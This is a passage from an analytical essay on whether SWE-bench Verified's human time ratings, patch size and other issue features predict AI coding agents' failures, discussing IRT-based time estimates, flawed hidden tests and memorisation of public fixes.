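*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual prediction by applying IRT to models' successes and failures to estimate how long tasks take people. If the method worked on individual issues, it would be strong evidence that the issues that take people longer are also harder for models.

They fitted the two-parameter model to one large table that combined METR's 170 original tasks with SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), GDPval (office work) and Cybench (security puzzles). About half of the table's cells had results, and many of those for SWE-bench Verified came from its public leaderboard. Each model attempted METR's tasks several times, so the researchers counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least half of its attempts.

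They then compared the fitted difficulties of METR's tasks with METR's human times and found a nearly straight line:

ln(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, so three units correspond to nearly 12 times as much. Kwa and colleagues found an almost equally strong relationship using average success rates, so IRT adds little within METR's own tasks. BRIDGE uses IRT so that the conversion can also be applied to benchmarks that different models have attempted.

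Once the line is fixed, it converts the difficulty of any task that models have attempted into an estimated human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at the difficulty that equals its ability. Liu and colleagues estimate that the best models of late 2025 had a horizon of about two hours, and that this horizon doubles roughly every six months. They present this as independent support for METR's trend. Their estimate draws on other benchmarks and newer models, but it uses METR's tasks to convert difficulty into hours, so an error in those tasks' times would affect both trends.

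### Do the estimates match the time ratings?

The fit did not use SWE-bench Verified's time ratings, so Liu and colleagues could use them to test the estimates. They checked whether each issue's estimated time fell in the bucket the annotators had chosen. They compared BRIDGE with a simpler method that uses the share of models that solved the issue instead of the fitted difficulty, and with two language models that read the issue and estimated the time directly. The table gives the percentage of issues each method put in the annotators' bucket.

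| Time bucket | Issues | BRIDGE | Success rate only | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 15 min | 194 | 77 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 min to 1 h | 261 | 18 | 1 | 57 | 0 |
| 1 to 4 h | 42 | 21 | 0 | 74 | 76 |
| over 4 h | 3 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| All | 500 | 41.6 | 38.6 | 36.0 | 6.6 |
| Weighted kappa | | 0.231 | 0.115 | 0.096 | 0.003 |

BRIDGE is the best of the four, but it is right less often than someone who always answered "15 minutes to 1 hour", which would be correct for 52% of the issues. Weighted kappa accounts for the fact that a constant answer carries no information about individual issues. Like Fleiss' kappa, it is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, but it penalises an estimate more heavily the further it is from the right bucket. BRIDGE's weighted kappa is 0.231, so the models' results contain only a little information about the time ratings.

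The method based on success rates put almost everything in the shortest bucket. METR's results include very weak models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, while the SWE-bench leaderboard has much stronger agents. The method therefore treats an issue that half of the leaderboard agents resolve as if it were as easy as a METR task that half of those older models solved, and gives it a similarly short time. This is the same problem as with issues P and Q, on a larger scale. BRIDGE improves on this method, which shows the value of estimating ability separately.

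The prompt put the two language models at a disadvantage that has little to do with their judgement. Unlike OpenAI with its annotators, Liu and colleagues told the models to count the time for writing proper tests and checking for side effects, and to lean towards higher estimates when uncertain. GPT-5.2 put no issue from the two shorter buckets in the bucket the annotators chose. It might still have ranked the issues well, because bucket accuracy penalises consistently long estimates in the same way as estimates in the wrong order.

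The same applies to BRIDGE. If all its time estimates were too short by the same factor, many issues would be placed in the wrong time bucket, but their ranking could still be perfect. A rank correlation between fitted difficulty and time bucket would separate errors in scale from errors in ranking, and it would be a better test of whether engineer time predicts failure.

Liu and colleagues report that the median estimate rises from each bucket to the next, but the estimates in different buckets could still overlap a great deal. Suppose the median estimates in two neighbouring buckets were 8 and 16 minutes, and individual estimates typically differed from their median by a factor of four. If we picked one issue from each bucket, the issue with the longer rating would have the longer estimate only 64% of the time.

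### Why the fit is weaker on SWE-bench Verified

Much of the loss comes from the narrower range of times, which would weaken both the fit of BRIDGE's line and METR's own correlation. If the times in SWE-bench Verified had a third of the spread of those in METR's tasks, R² would fall from 0.81 to about 0.33, even if the same line held for repository issues.

The error on a single task is also large compared with the buckets. If METR's times are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, an R² of 0.81 leaves a typical error of about a factor of four, which is the width of the bucket from 15 minutes to 1 hour. With errors of that size and no overall bias, a little over a third of the issues in that bucket would get an estimate inside it. BRIDGE's figure is 18%, so random error is probably not the only cause.

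The most likely problem with BRIDGE's time estimates is that they are too short. BRIDGE puts most of the benchmark between 1 minute and 1 hour, with the peak between 4 and 15 minutes, whereas the annotators put more than 60% of the issues above 15 minutes. BRIDGE takes its time scale from METR, whose contractors averaged 33 minutes on four issues from the annotators' shortest time bucket. On that scale, BRIDGE's estimates should be longer than the annotators' ratings, but they are shorter.

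Agents therefore seem to do better on these issues than on METR tasks that take people equally long. One possible reason is that the models were trained on the public repositories. Another is that developers have tuned many leaderboard scaffolds to SWE-bench.

The estimated times could also shift if the two sets of results are poorly linked. Only six models in Liu and colleagues' list have results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, and they tie the benchmark's difficulty scale to METR's: GPT-4 (the November 2023 version), GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If better scaffolds made these models one unit more able on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks, every SWE-bench Verified issue would look one unit easier and all the estimated times would be too short by a factor of 2.26, but the ranking of the issues would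 not change.

### Estimates of up to 64 hours

Some of BRIDGE's estimates reach 64 hours, although the annotators rated only three issues above 4 hours. A few of the annotators' ratings may be far too low, but the method can also produce very long estimates for issues that an engineer would fix quickly.

Low discrimination can cause this. Consider two issues that an agent of average ability resolves 10% of the time. The fitted difficulty is about 0.7 if the discrimination is 3, but about 4.4 if it is 0.5, because the flatter curve requires a much higher ability for a 50% chance. BRIDGE's conversion would give the low-discrimination issue about 20 times as much human time, although the average agent does equally well on both. An issue with arbitrary tests, which strong and weak agents pass mainly by luck, could therefore get a very long estimate.

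Discrimination is lower on SWE-bench Verified, averaging 1.80 compared with 3.92 on METR's tasks. Whether an agent resolves a given issue seems to depend less on general ability and more on details of the issue or the agent. But part of the difference may come from the data. Combining several attempts at each METR task into one result removes much of the luck, while a leaderboard entry typically has only one result per issue.

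Issues that no agent resolves may also lead to long time estimates. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out for Cybench because difficulty estimates for them are unreliable, but their comparison for SWE-bench Verified includes all 500 issues. In the example of an issue that 19 agents failed, changing only the prior shifted the estimated difficulty by 1.7 units, which would multiply the estimated human time by four on BRIDGE's scale.

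### A better match with measured times

BRIDGE did better on Cybench, where the human time for each puzzle is the time until someone first solved it in a competition. Its estimate was within a factor of two of that time for 12 of 13 puzzles, compared with 5 for Gemini 3 Pro, 2 for the method based on success rates and 1 for GPT-5.2. Some of BRIDGE's poor agreement with the ratings on SWE-bench Verified may therefore come from errors in the ratings, which nobody checked against measured times before publication. But 13 puzzles is a small sample, and even on these BRIDGE explained only 45% of the variation in time.

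Human time can help predict how hard a task is for models even if it doesn't fully determine that difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this in their reanalysis of METR's data by treating a task's difficulty as the sum of a part that depends on human time, a deviation shared by its family of similar tasks, and a deviation of its own. For repository issues, the family might be the repository. A predictor that explained the deviations would add information that engineer time cannot provide.

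## Do other properties of an issue predict failure better?

Predictors that combine many properties of an issue probably outperform the time rating, but no published study appears to have compared the two. Much of the predictors' advantage comes from the reference patch and the tests, which usually don't exist yet when a team decides whether to give an issue to an agent.

Before a fix, the team has the issue text, the repository and perhaps an engineer's guess at how long the work will take. OpenAI's annotators had already seen the solution when they rated the time each issue would take, so their ratings are not forecasts of this kind. The automatic rater in *SWE-smith*, trained on the 1,699 human ratings to predict an issue's time bucket, also receives the solution patch along with the issue, so its ratings are not forecasts either.

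### What each kind of information adds

Ge and colleagues measured how much predictions improve as more of this information becomes available. They first fitted the Rasch model to public results on SWE-bench Verified, which gave each issue a difficulty score. Claude Opus 4.6 then rated each issue on properties such as how much specialised knowledge it requires and how hard its cause would be to find. GPT-5.4 explored the repository's code and rated properties such as its scale.

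The researchers fitted a linear regression on four fifths of the issues to predict the difficulty scores from these ratings. They used it to predict the difficulty of the remaining fifth, combined that with each agent's known ability to predict whether the agent would resolve each issue, and compared the predictions with the agents' actual results. They repeated this until every issue had been in the fifth used for testing.

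| Information about the issue | AUC | Available before the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| None (every issue equally difficult) | 0.718 | yes |
| Issue text | 0.786 | yes |
| Issue text and repository | 0.797 | yes |
| Issue text, repository and tests | 0.833 | usually not |
| All of these and the reference patch | 0.845 | no |
| Difficulty fitted to agents' results on the same issues | 0.945 | no |

The last row is an upper limit for this kind of model because it uses the results the model is meant to predict. The issue text and repository together close about a third of the gap between the first row and this limit, and all four sources close a little over half. So a team choosing which open issues to delegate can expect a clearly smaller gain than the main result of about 0.84 suggests. Even the 0.786 for issue text may be too high for a private repository, because some of these public fixes may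 have been in Claude Opus 4.6's training data.

The tests and the patch contain much of the same information. Removing the tests from the full model lowers its AUC only from 0.845 to 0.837, and removing the patch instead lowers it only to 0.833. This makes sense, since a large change usually comes with more tests, and either one shows what the developers thought the issue required.

Predictions also get worse on an unfamiliar benchmark. When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on SWE-bench Pro, their best AUC was 0.696, compared with 0.571 for a baseline that used only each language model's overall ability.

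### Why a high AUC can say little about the issues

The 0.718 in the first row of the table comes entirely from differences between agents, whose results Ge and colleagues pooled.

Suppose a strong agent resolves 8 of 10 issues and a weak agent resolves 2 of the same 10. A predictor assigns every issue a 20% risk of failure for the strong agent and an 80% risk for the weak one. The pooled results contain 10 failures and 10 successes, which form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 64 pairs, the weak agent failed and the strong one succeeded, so the failure has the higher risk score. In 4 pairs, the strong agent failed and the weak one succeeded, so the failure has the lower score. The remaining 32 pairs are ties because both results belong to the same agent. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (64 + 16) / 100, or 0.80, even though the predictor uses no information about the issues.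 For either agent alone, the AUC would be 0.50.

Krsteski and Meyer got an AUC of 0.715 for the same reason when they gave every task the same difficulty. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, although this predictor still can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. They therefore recommend measuring how well a predictor ranks tasks within a benchmark.

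By that measure, their own predictions are much weaker. They used only information available before any agent attempts a task, mainly the task's description and a language model's reasoning about it. One useful signal was how uncertain smaller language models were about each successive word of that reasoning. The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when the whole benchmark was new. The length of the description alone gave only 0.09. These results cover many kinds of task, including mathematics and web browsing, so they don't show how well the method would rank SWE-bench Verified issues.

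### The size and spread of the change

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) avoids the pooling problem by studying a single agent, the model Qwen3-Coder-480B with the OpenHands scaffold. Al-Haque and Johnson analysed 45,769 tasks that this agent had attempted an average of 4.8 times each. They computed 54 features by fixed rules rather than from language-model ratings. They then trained decision trees (XGBoost) on 80% of the tasks to predict whether at least one attempt would succeed.

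On the other 20%, the AUC was 0.863. It was 0.846 with features of the patch alone, 0.839 with those of the repository, and 0.599 with those of the issue text. The three most important features were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate places edited, and the distance between those places. A fix scattered through a file was therefore harder for the agent than a compact one. Having many top-level directories in the repository also lowered the predicted chance of success.

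Repository features would probably predict failure less well on a new codebase than this result suggests. Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, so tasks from one repository could be in both the training and the test set. With about 29 tasks per repository on average, the trees could identify a repository by its size and shape and base their predictions on how often the agent had succeeded there. These features would also help less on SWE-bench Verified, where nearly half the issues come from Django and so have almost the same repository features.

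The tasks also differ from ordinary issues because at least 36,000 of them come from SWE-smith, which creates bugs artificially by several methods. *SWE-smith* reports that some of these methods produce much harder bugs than others. The shape of the patch may partly reveal which method created the bug, and therefore how hard it is, but real issues lack this clue.

Lee and colleagues tested their predictor, DARE, on real issues and many agents. They again defined difficulty as the share of agents that fail an issue. DARE predicts it by adding up a separate curve for each of 151 features. They trained DARE on 2,094 issues from other parts of SWE-bench and from the newer SWE-bench-Live, then used it to rank the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified by difficulty.

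DARE's difficulty ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the agents' actual failure rates, with a 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.67. When two issues had different failure rates, DARE identified the harder one 72% of the time. The median failure rate was 6% among issues it placed in the easiest fifth of its difficulty scale and 83% among those in the hardest fifth. On SWE-bench-Live, whose repositories are mostly different, the rank correlation was 0.48.

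Features of the code change, such as its size and structure, contributed most to DARE's predictions (27%), followed by features of the tests (20%). Across the four sets of issues that Lee and colleagues used, the code-change features on their own had an average rank correlation of 0.41 with failure rates, compared with only 0.05 for features of the issue description.

The two feature-based studies thus found little value in the issue text, whereas Ge and colleagues found it useful. This is probably because the feature-based studies recorded properties such as length, pronouns per sentence and the presence of an error message, while Ge and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 judge what the issue was asking for. A long, awkwardly written report can describe a trivial bug, so counting words would miss what an engineer notices when reading it.

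### Does a larger patch cause failure?

Agents fail more often on issues that need larger fixes. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which introduced SWE-bench-Live, reports that agents resolved 48% of issues whose reference patch changed fewer than five lines in one file, but less than 10% of those whose patch changed at least three files or more than 100 lines.

But issues with equally small patches can have very different pass rates. *DDBench* (2026) contains 31 debugging tasks in distributed systems, where several computers work together and the cause of an error may be far from where the error appears. Tasks with larger patches tended to have lower pass rates (a correlation of −0.63), yet pass rates for fixes of about six lines ranged from 10% to 90%.

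*Beyond Resolution Rates* similarly compared 12 SWE-bench Verified issues that none of its 19 agents resolved with 25 that all of them resolved. All 37 had reference patches that changed at most ten lines in one file. None of the patch features differed significantly between the groups, but the unresolved issues had more tests that had to change from failing to passing, an average of 2.4 compared with 1.2. Only five of the 90 features tested reached the usual threshold for significance, about as many as chance alone would produce. The difference in tests was the strongest result, so chance is a less convincing explanation for it.

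Controlled experiments suggest that the amount of editing is not the main obstacle. In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) generated artificial programs and varied one property at a time. When they raised the number of functions to edit from 5 to 200, the agents' performance remained nearly perfect because they often wrote scripts to make the repetitive changes.

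A second task required more understanding. The agent received two classes that did almost the same calculations and had to move the shared logic into a common parent class, leaving the differences in place. Accuracy fell as the classes grew from 5 to 200 lines, and the agent's reading and analysis increased far more than its editing. The edited code still worked correctly in over 90% of cases. In most failures, the agent did not identify differently written lines as equivalent, so it left too much code in the separate classes.

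These programs are much more artificial than Django or SymPy. But the experiments suggest that patch size could predict failure without causing it, because a large fix in a real repository usually also requires the agent to understand more code.

Lee and colleagues tried to use their predictions to prevent failures. For nine difficult issues, they gave an agent extra tools for whichever part of the work DARE had flagged, such as finding the right code or planning a complex change. The agent succeeded in 80% of 225 runs with the tools, compared with 55% of 225 runs without them. But they didn't test the tools on issues where DARE had flagged something else, so the tools might have helped regardless of what DARE flagged.

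### Which results can be compared?

The headline figures from these studies measure different things, though they look similar. The last column of the table below gives the score of a predictor that uses no information about individual issues.

| Predictor | Result | What it had to rank | Score without information about issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time bucket, for Claude Opus 4.5 | AUC 0.67 | one agent's results on 500 issues | 0.50 |
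| Al-Haque and Johnson, all features | AUC 0.863 | one agent's results on about 9,000 other tasks | 0.50 |
| Ge and colleagues, all information | AUC 0.845 | many agents' results on SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 |
| Krsteski and Meyer, before any attempt | rank correlation 0.40 | difficulty of tasks within 17 benchmarks | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues, 151 features | rank correlation 0.62 | average failure rates on SWE-bench Verified | 0 |

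The AUC of 0.845 that Ge and colleagues report for SWE-bench Verified is pooled over agents, so it can't be compared with the time bucket's AUC of 0.67 on the same benchmark, which isn't pooled. The rows of their table are comparable with each other because they all start from the same baseline of 0.718.

Al-Haque and Johnson calculated their AUC for different tasks and a different agent than those used for the time bucket's AUC of 0.67. Their agent succeeded on every attempt at half of the tasks and failed on every attempt at a third. Many of the tasks were therefore very easy or very hard, which makes them simpler to tell apart than the carefully screened issues in SWE-bench Verified.

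Predictions from issue text reached an AUC of 0.786 in one study and 0.599 in the other, but the gain over an uninformed predictor was smaller in the first study (0.07) than in the second (0.10). Neither comparison establishes which description of the text is better, because equal differences in AUC are not equivalent in a pooled test and a test of one agent.

The 0.62 from Lee and colleagues, which measures how well their features rank the same 500 issues, is the best result to compare with time ratings. Their other figure, 72% of pairs in the right order, would be an unfair comparison because it counts ties as mistakes, and about 43% of all pairs of issues in SWE-bench Verified share a time bucket.

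### Time ratings against patch size

No published study appears to report a correlation between the time buckets and failure rates averaged over many agents. A rough estimate from published failure counts, with the buckets numbered 1 to 4, gives a correlation with failure of 0.30 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The correlation with an average failure rate should be higher. We can estimate it by dividing 0.30 by the square root of the typical correlation between two agents' results. If that typical correlation is between 0.3 and 0.6, the estimate is about 0.39 to 0.55. This is below the 0.62 from 151 features, but strong for one label with four possible values.

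Two other sources give compatible results. Krsteski and Meyer compared fitted difficulty with human time for 1,676 tasks from several benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.42. *PatchRecall* (2026), a paper on using past patches to guide repairs, reports failure rates "across all agents" of 3.1%, 12.3%, 42.9% and 66.7% in the four time buckets. These rates match 6, 32, 18 and 2 issues in the buckets of SWE-bench Verified, so they probably count the issues that every agent in its comparison failed. The time bucket would predict those 58 failures with an AUC of 0.74, somewhat better than it predicts the failures of Claude Opus 4.5.

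The time ratings also weakly predict how many tokens (pieces of text) an agent processes. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.32 between the two (Kendall's, another rank measure). On about 7% of the issues rated under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than on the average issue rated above an hour.

Patch size, measured in lines, seems to predict failure no better than the time bucket. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes an agent that resolves 74.8% of SWE-bench Verified, close to Claude Opus 4.5's 76.4%. The number of lines the agent changed had a correlation of 0.20 with failure. Balepur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 for patch size across six models, and 0.20 for the number of times an agent read or analysed code. All these correlations are lower than the time bucket's 0.30.

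This comparison favours the time bucket in at least one way. A few very long patches can distort a correlation based on raw line counts, whereas grouping times into four buckets limits the effect of very long ones. When *Kozuchi Agent* groups its patches by size, the failure rate rises from 18% for patches of up to four lines to 58% for those above 100 lines. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate rises by a similar amount, from 12% in the shortest time bucket to 60% for issues rated at 1 to 4 hours.

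Both studies also counted lines in the agent's own patch instead of the reference patch. An agent that misunderstands an issue may write far too much code or far too little, so its patch can differ greatly from the one the annotators saw. The length of the agent's patch is known too late to help a team decide whether to delegate the issue, but it is available before review, and an unusually long patch could be a reason to review more carefully.

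### How to test whether time adds anything

The time rating might predict failure only because it rises with patch size. It might also reflect something patch size doesn't measure, such as an annotator's sense that a bug with a one-line fix would be hard to find. No published statistical model appears to include both the time rating and patch size, although the ratings, the reference patches and the results of more than a hundred agents are all public.

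A logistic regression could separate them:

ln(odds of failure) = agent + repository + a × ln(lines changed) + b × files changed + c × number of tests + time bucket

The odds of failure are the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding. The agent term accounts for differences in ability, which avoids the pooling problem, and the repository term stops Django from dominating the result. Each time bucket gets its own value, so moving from the first bucket to the second can have a different effect from moving from the second to the third.

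Researchers would fit this model twice, with and without the time bucket, and compare the predictions on issues not used for fitting. They should calculate the AUC separately for each agent and average the results. If the time bucket didn't improve that average, a team that knew the patch would gain nothing from it.

A simpler calculation shows how the answer depends on the overlap between the two predictors. The partial correlation measures how strongly time is related to failure after allowing for patch size:

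(r_TF − r_PF × r_TP) / √((1 − r_PF²) × (1 − r_TP²))

Suppose failure rate has a correlation of 0.40 with time rating and 0.50 with patch size. If time rating and patch size have a correlation of 0.60 with each other, the partial correlation between time rating and failure rate, controlling for patch size, is 0.14, so time rating still adds a little to the prediction. If time rating and patch size have a correlation of 0.80, the partial correlation is zero.

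With 500 issues, the standard error of a partial correlation would be about 0.045, so a partial correlation of 0.14 should be detectable. Adding agents would help much less than adding issues. A hundred agents would produce 50,000 results, but on the same 500 issues, of which only 45 have ratings above an hour.

The test would be somewhat biased in favour of patch size, because a line count is exact while three annotators often disagree about time. When a regression includes two correlated predictors, it tends to attribute some of the predictive value of the one measured with more error to the other. Researchers could reduce this bias by using all three original ratings to estimate the error in the time estimates and correct for it.

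Even a clear result would not show how useful a team's own estimates are, because the regression relies on the finished patch and on ratings by people who had seen it. To test real forecasts, researchers would need engineers to estimate times from the issue and repository alone. They could then add those estimates to a model that uses the same information, such as Ge and colleagues' model (AUC 0.797), and check whether its predictions improve.

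## Why did the difference between quick and slow issues nearly vanish in 2026?

The main reason is probably that the strongest models can now do tasks much longer than almost anything in SWE-bench Verified. But a stronger model should still fail slow issues more often than quick ones, and most of the strongest models barely do. Weaknesses of the benchmark could help explain this, because models may have memorised the public fixes and some hidden tests reject valid patches.

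These explanations predict different things. If models became able to resolve nearly all issues in this time range, their few remaining failures should still be mostly on the slower issues, and the difference should return on longer tasks. If they memorised the fixes, the difference should return on issues too new to be in their training data. If faulty tests cause the last failures, those failures should occur on the issues with faulty tests, whatever their time rating.

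### Did models outgrow the range?

The seven runs in Vals AI's comparison that resolve at least 95% of the benchmark fail 20.7 issues on average. The table shows how METR's curve would divide those failures among the buckets, using the slope from the earlier worked example (0.86). The first division uses the times implied by the annotators' ratings, and the second uses METR's contractor times.

| Time bucket | Issues | Predicted failures, rated times | Predicted failures, contractor times | Average failures of the seven runs |
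|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 15 min | 194 | 1.6 | 5.2 | about 6.0 |
| 15 min to 1 h | 261 | 12.2 | 11.4 | about 12.4 |
| 1 to 4 h | 42 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| over 4 h | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |

With the rated times, the curve predicts far too few failures on quick issues and too many on slow ones. Its predictions are much closer to the actual results with the contractor times, which are the fairer choice because METR fitted its curve mainly to measured times. METR timed nobody on the middle bucket's issues, so the hour used for them is a guess. The curve implies an AUC for the time bucket of 0.73 with the rated times and 0.60 with the contractor times, compared with about 0.55 for the seven runs' average failures. So the ratings may have exaggerated how much longer the slow issues take.

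A model would need a horizon of about 17 hours with the rated times, or 36 hours with the contractor times, to fail on so few issues. Both horizons are also plausible for models from mid-2026.

The speed of the change is harder to explain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, so it should have failed about 27 issues based on the rated times, or 50 based on the contractor times. It failed 109 in Vals AI's comparison. Even at the lower end of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, the curve predicts at most 90 failures. Something besides task length seems to have limited models in early 2026, and the next models overcame it within months.

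### How many issues have faulty tests?

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

In its audit of 138 issues that had often defeated o3, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each issue, and another team checked every one that any of them flagged. The 59.4% with serious flaws come to 82 issues:

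- For 49 issues, the tests insist on implementation details that the description doesn't specify, like the function name in the Pylint example.
- For 26 issues, the tests check behaviour that the description never mentions.
- The other 7 have miscellaneous flaws.

One issue whose tests check too much involves `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The human developers fixed three bugs in one change, and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees a description of only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

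The 82 flawed issues make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so if nobody could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. Flaws on this scale could account for most of Claude Opus 4.6's failures beyond the 27 predicted from the rated times. It failed 109 issues, which is exactly 82 plus 27, but the match is a coincidence, since some of the predicted failures would be on flawed issues anyway.

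Other estimates of the error rate are lower. In 2025, Brand and Denain put it between 5% and 10%. They found 85 issues that none of the top five leaderboard submissions had solved, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid, then applied that rate to the other hard issues. In a small check by METR, project maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

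These results conflict less than they seem to, because the reviewers answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether particular failed patches were correct. A patch can be wrong even when the tests are unfair. METR also didn't choose its 27 issues at random. The share of unfair issues is therefore uncertain, and OpenAI's 82 may include some whose tests a capable engineer could pass by following the project's conventions.

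### What does a score above 95% mean?

Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 issues, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. The weakest of the top seven runs failed 25, so it passed at least 57 of them. Either many of these tests are fairer than the reviewers thought, or the models had information that the issues didn't give them, so we can't tell from a score of 97% whether a model earned the last 13 points fairly.

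Unfair tests should also have widened the gap between quick and slow issues. Aggarwal and Hu's two language models flagged about 25 of the 194 quickest issues, but 26 of the 45 estimated to take over an hour, for having tests that required details the issue didn't mention. A model that failed every flagged issue and passed the rest would fail 13% of the quickest issues and 58% of those over an hour. Unfair tests may therefore help explain why Claude Opus 4.6 still failed more than half of the slow issues despite its long horizon.

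The difference could vanish only if later models passed slow issues that Aggarwal and Hu had flagged. Claude Opus 5 failed only four issues above an hour, so it passed at least 22 of the 26 flagged ones. If those flags are mostly right, the gap closed partly because models learned to meet requirements that they were not given. They could have done this by inferring what the project's developers would write, or by having memorized their code.

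### Have the models seen the fixes?

OpenAI first noticed signs of memorisation when GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that isn't explicitly requested in the issue description. GPT-5.2 added the parameter after its written reasoning included the fact that it was introduced around Django 4.1. Many Django developers today would also know about this later version, and such knowledge doesn't require memorising the benchmark, but it doesn't help fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

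For each issue, OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns to try different prompts. It could see the reference patch and the tests, so a second model checked the strongest examples to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

All three models reproduced details of some fixes. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 wrote the lines that stop Django from querying its database when a username is missing. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the deleted code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the main change and details of the description from only the issue's identifier. OpenAI published examples but no count of memorised issues. A model that can recall a fix when prompted for it also may not use it while working as an agent.

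Krsteski and Meyer compared agents' success rates on two of OpenAI's examples with the difficulty they had predicted from the task descriptions. Agents solved the username issue 72% of the time, more often than predicted, as one would expect if they remembered the fix. They solved the `edit_only` issue 9% of the time, much less often than predicted. Most agents in the data evidently didn't know about the parameter or didn't think to use it.

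Memorisation would close the gap only if it helped more on slow issues. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It first tested whether a model could complete distinctive snippets from a repository, a sign that the model had trained on that code. It then checked whether each fix was still in the repository at the model's training cutoff. If so, it treated the issue as contaminated and recalculated the resolve rates without it.

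The table combines their results for the ten best leaderboard submissions as of October 2025.

| Time bucket | Resolve rate, all issues | Resolve rate, contaminated issues removed |
|---|---|---|
| under 15 min | 85% | 81% |
| 15 min to 1 h | 71% | 70% |
| 1 to 4 h | 37% | 28% |

Removing the contaminated issues widens the gap between the quickest issues and those estimated to take 1 to 4 hours, from about 49 to 53 percentage points. Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder.

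The way they removed issues could produce the same result without memorisation. Their similarity check finds a fix only if every part of it has a close match in the later code, and a large fix has more parts that developers may have rewritten. For most submissions, 60% of the issues estimated to take 1 to 4 hours survived the filter, compared with 29% of the quickest. The surviving slow issues may therefore have larger fixes than the ones removed, which would make them harder even without memorisation. At most 25 slow issues remained per submission, so a few unusual ones could also affect the result.

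The effect of contamination was also shrinking. Removing contaminated issues lowered the resolve rate of the best GPT-4 submission from 22% to 13%, but lowered the rate of a 2025 submission using Doubao-Seed only from 79% to 75%. If memorisation closed the gap between quick and slow issues, its effect must have grown again in 2026, which these results don't cover.

### What happens when the code looks unfamiliar?

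Disguising the repository is a more direct test of memory. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts near the fix without changing what the code did. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The bug remained, and they still used the original tests to check whether the agent had fixed it.

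Resolve rates fell for all four models:

| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 issues that showed the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, renaming hurt performance more than any other single change. The agents spent more than 80% of their extra actions exploring the repository. On one Django issue, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but wrote the same patch.

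Strange names might make code harder for anyone to follow, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new issues. All date from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 19 issues both with and without the disguise, which supports the idea that familiarity explains the loss on SWE-bench Verified. But a proportional loss would have been only four or five issues, which chance could hide.

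These models seem to gain about 6 to 14 points from familiar code, but Chen and colleagues don't break that gain down by time bucket. It might be larger for slow issues, because they usually involve more code to find and understand. None of the four models was strong enough to close the gap between quick and slow issues, so running the same experiment on Claude Opus 5 would be more informative.

Model developers have tried to screen out memorised issues. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper on a newer coding benchmark, Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7 and left the flagged issues out of its headline scores. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of another Anthropic evaluation, describes a Claude-based auditor that looks for copied code and distinctive comments in each patch, and discounts similarities that any competent programmer would produce.

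This kind of screening can miss a subtler advantage, which is that a model may have memorized where the relevant code is. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models recalled the relevant file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% on other repositories. An agent that recalls the right path can write an original patch and still skip the search that would have taken an engineer an hour.

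### Do slow issues look harder to maintainers?

Hidden tests can also mask a difference between quick and slow issues by accepting patches that maintainers would reject. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches covered 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

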